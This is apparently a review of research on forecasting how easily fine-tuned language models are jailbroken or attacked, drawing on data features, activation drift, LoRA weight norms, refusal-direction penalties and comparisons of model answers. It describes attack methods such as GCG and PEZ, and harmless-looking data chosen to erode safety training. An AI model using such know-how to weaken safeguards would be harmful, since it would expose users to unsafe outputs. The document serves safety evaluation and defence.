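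The forecast saves time by skipping the attacks, which took 4,677 of the 4,808 seconds. Fine-tuning took the other 131 seconds, less than computing the features. A developer could therefore fine-tune the model first and use measurements of it to improve the forecast without adding much time. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this but chose to study the data alone.

A developer could also run a smaller attack. At the same speed, attacking 20 texts instead of 100 would take about 16 minutes, and the ASR would have a standard error of up to 11 points. A forecast that is usually within 4 or 5 points is faster and more accurate. However, nobody knows whether that accuracy would hold for a corpus unlike these nine, whereas the error of a small attack is easy to calculate.

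Training the predictor also requires fine-tuning and attacking hundreds of models first. Collecting the 500 cases took 72 hours. At the time saved per dataset in this example, the predictor would make up those hours after about 56 new datasets.

### Dense or sparse embeddings

Dang and colleagues wanted to explain robustness as well as predict it, but they contradict themselves about the effects of the most influential features. In their main results, they write that datasets with more separated classes produce more vulnerable models, but also that adding classes makes the classes overlap more, which also makes models more vulnerable. Later in the paper, they conclude that sparser embeddings lead to more robust models, but on their conference poster they state that denser embeddings do.

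Density and separation are different properties. Multiplying every embedding by ten moves the texts ten times further apart, which makes them much sparser. But $S_B$ and $S_W$ both rise a hundredfold, so FR stays the same. A correlation between FR and robustness therefore cannot show whether dense or sparse embeddings are better.

Other research suggests that separated classes should make a classifier more robust. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can be robust only if the examples of at least one class are concentrated in a very small part of the space of possible inputs. Concentration is not sufficient, because all the classes might occupy the same small region. But a robust classifier exists if each class has its own region and few of its examples lie close to another class's region.

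This theorem does not guarantee that fine-tuning will find the robust classifier. It also concerns small numerical changes to the input itself, so it does not apply directly to sentence embeddings or to attacks that replace words.

Measurements on images agree with the theory. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measures a dataset's label sharpness, which is high when very similar images have different labels. Networks trained on data with sharper labels were generally more vulnerable to a one-step attack. The correlation between label sharpness and the increase in loss under attack ranged from 0.18 to 0.77 across six networks and four perturbation limits. Medical scans had sharper labels than ordinary photographs, so other differences between the two kinds of image may account for some of the correlation.

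The correlations that Dang and colleagues found may reflect the type of task. A general-purpose sentence encoder probably places positive and negative reviews of the same product close together and encyclopedia entries on different topics far apart, so review datasets would have poorly separated classes. They also have few classes and, because reviews are long, many unique tokens. Dang and colleagues associate all three properties with robustness, so the correlations would appear even if models fine-tuned on reviews had lower ASRs for some unrelated reason. Researchers could test this by varying one property at a time within a corpus, for example by keeping 2, 5 or 14 of the encyclopedia's topics.

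### Risky data for chat models

The fine-tuning data for a chat model usually have no classes to separate, so researchers have examined what the data resemble. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that safety training wears off faster if the later fine-tuning data are similar to the safety data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from Llama 2, each with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were similar to the later task, dissimilar to it or chosen at random.

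After fine-tuning on Alpaca, models with 5,000 similar safety examples had a harmfulness score of 44.7%, compared with 39.7% for models with 5,000 dissimilar ones. The gap widened to 10.3 points when Hsiung and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. The pattern was not consistent, because with only 1,000 safety examples, random selection did worst, at 56.3%. Similarity made little difference when the fine-tuning data were openly harmful and the researchers added no defence. The amount of safety data had a larger effect than similarity. After training on Alpaca, the score was 55.3% with no safety examples and 32.3% with all of the roughly 7,700 available.

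Individual training examples can also be scored for risk. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, ran examples of safe and unsafe answers through three chat models and found the main directions that each kind of answer occupies in the activations. For a training example with activations $h$, they then calculated

$$\text{risk} = \phi(h, U_{\text{unsafe}}) - \phi(h, U_{\text{safe}}), \qquad \phi(h,U) = \frac{\lVert UU^\top h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

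and averaged the result over the three models. The columns of $U$ are the main directions, and $\phi$ is the share of the activation's squared length that lies along them. If this share is 0.60 for the unsafe directions and 0.45 for the safe ones, the risk is 0.15.

Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned four other models on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on a standard set of harmful requests.

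| Fine-tuning data | Phi-3 medium | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 62.0% | 32.1% | 44.1% | 24.2% |
| Random examples removed | 59.1% | 29.5% | 41.8% | 22.1% |
| Riskiest examples removed | 17.2% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 8.8% |

The comparison with random removal shows that the scores identify examples that matter, and the scores transferred to models that were not used to calculate them. But they only rank examples within a dataset, so a developer would still need a way to convert them into a forecast for the whole dataset.

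### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a chat model would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning. They ran the training examples through the original model, averaged the activations at each layer, and steered the model with these averages, at strength $\alpha$, while it answered test questions. This is meant to imitate the effect of training on the data in about a fifth of the computing time. The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B, which gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning.

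| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none on safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure computer code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure computer code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly forecast a rise for all four datasets, but assuming that fine-tuning always weakens safety would have given the same forecast. It ranked both instruction datasets as more harmful than both code datasets, when the reverse was true. Its average error was 4.0 points, barely better than the 4.2 points from assuming no change. Even this comparison favours the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best result, which a developer cannot do before training the model.

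Asking a language model to read the data may work better. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could tell which behaviour a dataset would cause. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time and machine-learning researchers 63%, against 50% for guessing. Identifying a behaviour is easier than estimating an ASR, but a language model that reads the data would be a useful baseline for any method based on activations.

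### The same data with a different model or learning rate

A forecast from data alone works only if the upstream model and the training method stay the same. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning on the same Alpaca examples produced ASRs from 24.2% to 62.0%, depending on the model. *DataRx* (2026) measures how fine-tuning on specific tasks changes the ASR of three chat models. With the same data, raising the learning rate tenfold made the increase in ASR substantially larger for all three models on most tasks.

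Dang and colleagues avoided these complications by fitting a separate predictor for each model in their main tests and holding the learning rate, the number of epochs and the number of training texts constant, so their method cannot show what would happen with more data. For image models, the amount of data seems to have a modest effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) found that, across 36 vision models, ten times as much training data lowered ASR by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%.

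Measuring the fine-tuned model as well as its data would capture some of what a forecast from the data alone misses. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of measurement to study jailbreak success.

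## Predicting attack success from drift in a model's activations

Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, and the size of this shift, called drift, might indicate how much of its safety training the model has lost. A developer could measure drift without attacking the model. Pandey and colleagues tested the idea on six versions of one chat model and concluded that certain features of the fine-tuning data, such as toxic prompts, increase drift and so make a model easier to jailbreak. In their results, models fine-tuned on openly harmful answers drifted further and were jailbroken more often. But drift did not reliably rank the models fine-tuned on harmless data by how easily they were jailbroken, and newer studies suggest that the direction of the shift matters more than its size.

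### Six versions of Llama 3.1

Pandey and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model on six sets of questions and answers. One was Alpaca, with 52,002 general instructions. Three covered electrical engineering (1,131 examples), law (500) and cybersecurity (476). The last two, LLM-LAT and a circuit-breaking dataset from the company Gray Swan, each contained almost 5,000 harmful requests with answers that comply.

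They attacked every model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, three automated methods of searching for an adversarial prompt, and allowed five attempts per attack. They used a classifier to judge the answers.

| Fine-tuning data | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
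| Law | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Harmful (LLM-LAT) | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Harmful (circuit-breaking) | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

The two harmful datasets clearly weakened the model, as expected from Qi and colleagues' earlier experiments. Pandey and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 7B and attacked them with PEZ. The circuit-breaking data raised ASR from 23.0% to 54.0% in Qwen and from 21.3% to 52.5% in Falcon, while none of the harmless datasets raised it by more than 1.2 points.

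### A rise of four prompts

Pandey and colleagues also conclude that the legal and cybersecurity data made Llama more vulnerable, citing the rise in its attack success rate under GCG from 13.8% to 18.8%. Their results by category of request imply a test set of 80 prompts: 12 on drugs and chemicals, 21 on copyright, 16 on cybercrime, 17 on manipulation and 14 on other crime. The increase is therefore from 11 successful attacks to 15.

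If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1375\times0.8625}{80}+\frac{0.1875\times0.8125}{80}} \approx 0.058,$$

or 5.8 points, slightly more than the rise itself. Both models faced the same prompts, which can make a comparison more precise, but not by enough here. Even if four prompts began to work after fine-tuning and none stopped working, a rise or fall that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. For the legal model, the categories show that at least one prompt did stop working. It gained three successes on copyright, which covers requests such as reproducing song lyrics, and two on manipulation, but lost one on cybercrime.

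Larger tests found almost no change in ASR. On 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the original model had an ASR of 17.0% and the four harmlessly fine-tuned models had ASRs between 17.0% and 17.75%, a difference of at most three requests. On 280 ready-made jailbreak prompts, none of the four differed from the original by more than one successful attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 13.8% to 18.8%, a researcher would need about 850 independent prompts for each model.

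So attack success varies little among the four harmless datasets, which leaves little for any measurement to predict beyond the large difference between them and the two harmful ones.

### Drift between checkpoints

To measure representation drift, Pandey and colleagues saved each model every 50 training steps and compared its activations with those from the previous checkpoint:

$$\Delta_{\cos}(t) = 1 - \frac{h_t^\top h_{t-50}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-50}\rVert}.$$

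Here $h_t$ is the model's activation vector at step $t$. Drift is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and 1 if it turns by 90°. A turn of 1° gives a drift of about 0.00015.

The formula measures how fast the activations are turning, not how far they have moved from the original model. If they turn by 1° in each of ten intervals, the ten drift values are the same whether the turns are all in one direction or alternate back and forth. In the first case, the activations end up 10° from where they began, a drift of 0.015 from the original model. In the second, they end up where they started.

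The table shows each model's drift and the size of its LoRA matrices, which is discussed below. The last column is the average success rate, over the ten checkpoints, of an attack that optimises the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) instead of its words.

| Fine-tuning data | Drift summed over 500 steps | Drift in last 50 steps | LoRA norm at step 500 | Embedding attack, average success |
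|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.0110 | 0.00256 | 18.79 | 65.8% |
| Engineering | 0.0013 | 0.00006 | 18.81 | 60.9% |
| Law | 0.0013 | 0.00015 | 18.70 | 63.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.0010 | 0.00005 | 18.75 | 62.6% |
| Harmful (LLM-LAT) | 0.0274 | 0.00011 | 19.29 | 69.3% |
| Harmful (circuit-breaking) | 0.0418 | 0.00011 | 19.78 | 69.8% |

The latest drift value would have been a misleading warning sign. The harmful models changed quickly at first and then almost stopped, while the Alpaca model changed faster and faster. In the last interval, it drifted 24 times as much as either harmful model.

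Summed drift is highest for the two harmful models, but it does not predict attack success among the others. The Alpaca model drifted 8 to 11 times as much as the three specialist models, yet its mean ASR under the three prompt attacks was 20.4%, within the specialists' range of 20.0% to 21.7%.

The embedding attack provides the best evidence that drift predicts attack success. It already succeeded on 62.5% of prompts against the original model, and its results at individual checkpoints showed no consistent trend. At step 300, for example, it worked better on the legal model (71.3%) than on the circuit-breaking one (66.3%). Averaging each model's results across checkpoints removes some of this noise, and the averages rank the six models in almost the same order as summed drift does, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Pandey and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it would need repeating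 on new models because the averages for the four harmless models lie within 5 points of one another. The comparison suggests that a forecast should use accumulated drift rather than current drift. In the circuit-breaking model, drift fell to about a hundredth of its peak while the attack's success rate stayed near 70%.

### The size of the LoRA matrices

Pandey and colleagues also measured the fine-tuning update directly. They calculated the Frobenius norm of LoRA's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, in each layer, averaged over $T$ checkpoints. For $A$ in layer $\ell$, this is

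$$\overline{\mathcal F}_A^{(\ell)} = \frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(A_{t_k}^{(\ell)}[i,j]\big)^2}.$$

A matrix with entries 3 and 4 and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 5. The norms rose more during harmful fine-tuning, most visibly in layers 17, 24 and 31.

The total norms differ by only a few per cent, because most of each total was present before training had much effect. LoRA normally starts $A$ at random values, and after 50 steps all six totals were between 18.5 and 18.8. By step 500, the harmful models had reached 19.3 and 19.8. Among the other four, the order was the reverse of what we would expect if a larger norm predicted a higher ASR. The engineering model had the largest norm and the lowest mean ASR, and the legal model had the smallest norm and tied for the highest mean ASR.

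The norms of $A$ and $B$ also depend on how LoRA divides the correction $BA$ between them. Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ changes both norms but leaves $BA$, and therefore the model's behaviour, the same. The norm of $BA$ avoids this problem.

### Correlations with features of the data

Pandey and colleagues compared ASR with 13 features of the fine-tuning data, different from the 13 in Dang and colleagues' predictor for text classifiers. Six had a significant rank correlation with ASR:

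| Feature | Correlation with ASR |
|---|---|
| Length of responses | 0.714 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.708 |
| Toxicity of responses | 0.701 |
| Lexical diversity of prompts | 0.613 |
| Sentiment of prompts | −0.664 |
| Lexical diversity of responses | −0.714 |

Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, so the lexical diversity of a response depends partly on its length.

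The paper gives a p-value of 0.0009 for the correlation of 0.714. The usual test for a correlation $r$ among $n$ cases calculates

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With $n = 18$, $t$ is 4.08 and the p-value is 0.0009, so the analysis seems to have counted each of the three attacks on each of the six models as a separate case. With only the six models as cases, $t$ is 2.04 and the p-value is about 0.11. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant, and none of the 13 does.

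A feature that only distinguishes harmful data from harmless data would also produce correlations of about this size. If a feature ranked the two harmful datasets above the other four but ordered the datasets randomly within each group, its average rank correlation with ASR would be 0.69. Prompt toxicity fits this description, averaging about 0.03 in the harmful datasets and less than 0.002 in the Alpaca, engineering and legal data. Even without a model that predicts jailbreak success, a developer could suspect that fine-tuning a chat model on thousands of answers to criminal requests will weaken its safety.

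### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. For Pandey and colleagues, the cause $T$ is a feature of the data, the intermediate variable $M$ is drift, and the outcome $Y$ is the embedding attack's success at each checkpoint. In the simplest version, with straight-line relationships, the researcher fits two equations:

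$$M = aT + \text{error}, \qquad Y = c'T + bM + \text{error}.$$

If toxicity rises by one unit, drift changes by $a$, which changes ASR by $ab$, the indirect effect. The direct effect, $c'$, is the change in ASR when toxicity rises by one unit but drift stays the same. The total effect is $ab + c'$, and the share mediated by drift is $ab/(ab+c')$.

| Data feature | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect | Share mediated |
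|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Prompt length | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.84 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 | −0.01 | −0.60 | 0.99 |
| Prompt diversity | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| Response toxicity | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Response diversity | −0.89 | 0.12 | −0.77 | 1.15 |

Pandey and colleagues infer that toxic prompts make a model vulnerable mainly by increasing drift. They draw the same conclusion from the high shares for sentiment and prompt diversity, but those indirect effects are not significant (p = 0.18 and 0.12). They also infer a direct effect of response toxicity, which is not significant either (p = 0.59).

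Two of the shares are greater than 1. This can happen when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, so the shares can't be read as percentages of the effect. The p-values for the six total effects all lie between 0.039 and 0.047, so none would be significant after correcting for testing six features.

Even with precise estimates, the analysis would establish causes only if nothing else affected both drift and ASR. The harmful datasets differ from the others in topic, size, response length and willingness to comply, as well as toxicity. Training a model to comply could raise both drift and ASR without either causing the other. A better test would change one feature at a time, for instance by rewording harmful requests to be less toxic, or limit drift and measure whether ASR fell. Pandey and colleagues leave to future work whether screening datasets in advance can predict a model's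 vulnerability.

### Size and direction of weight changes

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, examined more models and set the hypotheses in advance. The study covers 38 LoRA adapters (sets of $A$ and $B$ matrices) for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model. Ten came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Others came from DPO with the preferences reversed, so the model learned to favour the more harmful response or the less helpful one.

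For each weight change $BA$, Paul measured its size, how evenly it was spread over different directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of the average ordinary adapter. A classifier used these measurements to estimate the probability that the adapter had drifted. Across 24 adapters, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests.

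This is a model-level association, but it comes mostly from the gap between two groups. The ordinary adapters had drift probabilities near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999. If all 14 DPO adapters had a higher ASR than the ten ordinary ones, a score that separated the groups but was random within them would have an average correlation of 0.73 with ASR.

Within the group trained to prefer harmful responses, the norm of the weight change had a correlation of about 0.99 with ASR. Training time was almost as strongly correlated (0.986), and a developer knows the training time without inspecting the weights. The adapters trained to be unhelpful serve as a control. For the same number of steps, their weight changes were about as large, but their mean ASR was 15.3%, compared with 26.6% for the adapters trained to be harmful and 11.2% for the ordinary ones. The norm therefore helps only when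 the developer knows what kind of training produced it. In a pilot, the norm would not have revealed the problem, because after 600 steps of reversed DPO it was within 4% of the average for ordinary adapters.

The classifier failed on adapters that Paul built by writing a steering direction into the weights. It rated all of them as less drifted than any DPO adapter. This is hard to interpret because those models could produce only repetitive nonsense. A small automatic judge gave them an attack success rate of 99.4%, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers in a sample of 300.

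Springer and colleagues tried to account for direction in 28 models: seven datasets, two base models, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ is the weight change and $F$ measures how sensitive safe responses are to each direction, their overlap score is

$$\mathrm{OS} = \Delta^\top F\,\Delta.$$

For example, suppose safe behaviour is 100 times as sensitive to the first of two weights as to the second. Then a change of (1, 0.1) scores about 100 and a change of (0.1, 1) scores 2, although both have the same length. The score can therefore separate harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning when the size of the change might not.

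However, the overlap score did not clearly distinguish harmless datasets from one that only looks harmless, which is the case where a forecast would be most valuable. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on these examples raised the harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples.

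Even when a model moves in a dangerous direction, its safety may not fall steadily. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned a copy of a model on harmful data and used the resulting weight change as a danger direction. They then tracked how far Qwen3 8B moved along it while training on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. Early in training, the model moved from 0 to 6.0 along this direction, while its safety score from an automatic rater fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. A linear forecast from the early trend would not have predicted this drop.

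### Limiting drift in the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, restricted drift and measured the effect on attacks, an experiment that the mediation analysis could not replace. They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and Alpaca, and recalculated each model's refusal direction during training. Its cosine similarity to the original direction fell most in the first epoch, and the layers near the output drifted strongly in all three models.

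To limit this drift, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\sum_{\ell,j}\big|\,r_\ell^\top h_\ell^{(t)}(j) - r_\ell^\top h_\ell^{(0)}(j)\,\big|.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss, $r_\ell$ is the original refusal direction in layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell^{(t)}(j)$ is the activation at token $j$ of a training answer after $t$ steps. The penalty grows as activations move along the refusal direction, but not as they move at right angles to it. One version applied a weak penalty throughout training, and another applied a strong penalty at first and then removed it.

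| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Weak penalty throughout | Strong early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

These rates are averages over two sets of plain harmful requests and four types of jailbreak. The models learned the reasoning task about as well with the penalty as without it, so the penalty did not work just by preventing learning. This is good evidence that something the penalty restrains contributes to the loss of safety. Applying the same penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal. ASR remained well above its original level in every model, so other causes may also contribute.

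In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning also reduced drift in a related direction, the harmfulness direction. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning turned this direction by an average of 54.4° without the defence and 20.4° with it. Without the defence, the probability that a model would begin its answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that drift and ASR rose together as Llama 3.1 8B trained on ten harmful examples, but this is only one training run, and any two quantities that increase during a run will be correlated.

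None of these experiments tests whether the angle ranks models that have all had the same kind of fine-tuning. A single angle also may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning shifted a model's activations for harmful prompts towards compliance. The same activations also moved slightly towards greater perceived harmfulness, and harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the harmfulness signal alone would have missed the loss of safety.

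An average over all layers could also miss the change. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply small weight changes affect refusals, and found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made the last layer 11.2 times as sensitive, while many middle layers became less sensitive. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening could halve ASR without changing the weights. The model evidently still had most of what it needed to refuse, so a large loss of safety can occur without a large change in activations.

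### Sample size and reference models

Testing whether drift predicts attack success takes many more independently trained models than most of these studies have. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five requires about 29 independent models, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 as reliably requires about 85. Pandey and colleagues measured drift in six. Paul's 24 models come closer, but they share one base model, and many differ only in random seed or training time.

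Repeated training runs would show how much of the variation is due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied among five models fine-tuned on Alpaca in nearly the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured such effects in 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They took 75 pre-trained models, three for each of 25 pre-training datasets, and gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples.

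The order of the fine-tuning data accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the pre-training data for 49%, and differences between pre-training runs on the same data for 32%. No measurement of the fine-tuning data could predict the part due to order, but a measurement of the fine-tuned model might.

The choice of base model also affects which attacks work. Two models from the same pre-training run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in 67% of pairs after a change in the order of the safety training, but in 27% after a new pre-training run. A relationship between drift and ASR among versions of one Llama model might therefore depend on that model's particular weaknesses, and researchers should test it on models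 with a different base.

Drift also needs a reference point, because all fine-tuning moves activations. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) used internal changes to look for the task on which an attacker had poisoned a model's training data, which is a different problem from predicting jailbreaks. Across 108 poisoned models, measures that compared the change in activations with the average change in clean fine-tuned models always placed the poisoned task among the top three, while measures that compared the poisoned model only with its base did not. To apply the same approach to jailbreaks, a developer could fine-tune several models on harmless data of the same size and type, then check whether the new model has moved further than they did or in a different direction. Training those reference models would take some of the time that a forecast is meant to save.

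## Predicting attack success from a model's behaviour and size

A forecast based on activations is useful only if it beats simpler ones. A developer can run a few attacks and count the successes, compare the model's answers with those of models that others have already attacked, or use facts such as the model's size. Fifty attacks give a rough estimate of attack success rate (ASR) with a known margin of error. Comparing answers improves on counting successes mainly when the developer can send only five or ten prompts. Size helps compare some unrelated models, but it cannot rank fine-tuned versions of the same model.

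### Estimating ASR from 50 attacks

A developer can estimate the true ASR $p$ on a large set of attacks by drawing $n$ of them at random and measuring the share $\hat p$ that succeeds. The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 attacks and a true ASR of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within about 14 points of the true ASR.

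Applied to the observed rate, this formula fails when few attacks succeed. After no successes in 50 tries, it gives a margin of error of zero. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use the Wilson interval for chat models, which avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

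For 50 attacks it gives these ranges:

| Successful attacks | Estimated ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 10 | 20% | 11–33% |
| 15 | 30% | 19–44% |
| 25 | 50% | 37–63% |

The choice of formula for the confidence interval matters at this sample size. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) found that, with 50 cases, a common method for 95% confidence intervals captured the true value only 88.7% of the time, while a corrected resampling method captured it 94.3% of the time.

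Comparing two models takes more attacks than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 20% and 30% requires about 290 attacks on each model. Detecting a difference as small as the 1.7 points between Pandey and colleagues' engineering and legal models would take about 9,000 on each.

These margins account only for chance in which attacks the developer sampled. They do not account for the judge's mistakes or for attacks outside the larger set.

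### Comparing a model's answers with those of known models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to get more out of a small sample by using records of other models. Their method needs only the models' answers. It sends the same $m$ prompts to every model and converts each answer into an embedding. If $\mu_{ij}$ is the embedding of model $i$'s answer to prompt $j$, averaged over repeated answers if there are any, the distance between models $i$ and $i'$ is

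$$D_{ii'} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{ij}-\mu_{i'j}\rVert^2}.$$

If the answers to four prompts differ by 2, 2, 1 and 0, the distance is $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$. Multidimensional scaling then gives each model a position in eight dimensions, keeping the distances between positions as close as possible to $D$. A regression predicts the new model's ASR from its position. The simplest version averages the ASRs of the nearest models whose ASR is known.

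The main test used 2,622 prompts and 79 chat models from a collection of 82 by 24 providers. Each prompt was the last message of a longer jailbreak conversation, sent on its own. Helm, Liu and Yang split the models at random 200 times, each time treating 50 as known and 29 as new. The ASR they predicted covers all 2,622 prompts, including 254 harmless questions, so a model that answered all of these and refused everything else would score almost 10%.

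They compared the method with the average ASR of all known models, the average for the same provider, and the success rate on the prompts sent to the new model. The geometry worked best when combined with that small-sample rate. With a judge that looked for refusal phrases, the combination had a lower average error than the small sample alone, by 5.2 points for five prompts, 2.4 for ten and 0.3 for fifty. It also beat the provider average with five or more prompts.

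A Rasch model was a stronger baseline. It estimates a model's vulnerability while accounting for differences in how hard the attacks are. With five prompts, its average error was 12.5 points, and adding the geometry and the small-sample rate reduced this to 10.8. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model did better than the geometry alone.

The combined method was also good at finding the most vulnerable quarter of the models. With 50 prompts, its average precision was 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random ranking. Helm, Liu and Yang report that this takes about 98% fewer prompts than a full evaluation, a saving that any sample of 50 from the 2,622 prompts would give. At that sample size, the combined method gave 84% of its weight to the small-sample rate, so most of the saving comes from sampling.

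The choice of judge had a larger effect than any of these refinements. Average ASR across the 79 models was 51.3% when the judge searched for refusal phrases and 22.6% when GPT-4o-mini classified whether the model had helped. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so a developer can compare models using either judge, but scores from one aren't comparable with scores from the other.

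### New families and fine-tuned versions

The 82 models include some related models but no set of fine-tuned versions of one base model. The random splits also did not keep related models in the same group. For example, three of the models are releases of GPT-4o, and when one was in the test group, there was an 87% chance that at least one of the others was among the known models.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, tested the same method more strictly on ordinary benchmarks by leaving out a whole model family at a time. With four legal questions, the method's average error was 6.8 points, compared with 19.6 for scoring those four answers alone and 9.3 for predicting the average of the known models. With 64 maths questions, its error was 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for scoring the answers alone. The method can therefore work for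 an unfamiliar family, at least for ordinary abilities, but its advantage can disappear with more questions.

A theorem in the same paper guarantees that the method will eventually beat direct scoring if there are enough known models. It assumes that scores change gradually with position:

$$|y - y'| \leq \gamma\,\lVert \psi - \psi'\rVert,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two models' scores and $\psi$ and $\psi'$ their positions. It also assumes that some known model will lie close to any new one. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the nearest known model is 0.1 away, their scores differ by at most 5 points. If fine-tuning has moved the new model 0.8 away from every known model, the difference could be 40 points.

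Known models may also have been tested on different prompts. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* by comparing answers to similar questions as well as identical ones. On 18 benchmark tasks, with one question per task, this reduced the average error from 17.1 to 13.7 points. They did not test the method on jailbreaks.

In a second experiment, Helm, Liu and Yang gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, which is the closest they come to testing fine-tuned versions of one model. All 100 versions have the same weights, but their ASRs ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The most vulnerable quarter was harder to find among these versions than among the unrelated models, with an average precision of 0.73 compared with 0.84 using ten prompts, and 0.86 compared with 0.94 using fifty. Fine-tuned versions might be easier or even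 harder to sort, since fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Choosing a defence from a similar model

Helm, Liu and Yang also used the distances to choose defences. Each defence was one example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. They tested 220 examples on 23 models and recorded which one lowered each model's ASR most. Each remaining model then received the example that had worked best on its nearest neighbour among the 23.

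On 30 models, this lowered ASR by 32.7 points according to the phrase-matching judge, while using an example chosen from a model by the same provider lowered it by 28.6. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Much of the benefit came from a few good examples. On the 15 models with complete data, giving every model the single best example would have lowered ASR by 28.2 points, slightly more than the 27.6 from matching each model to its neighbour.

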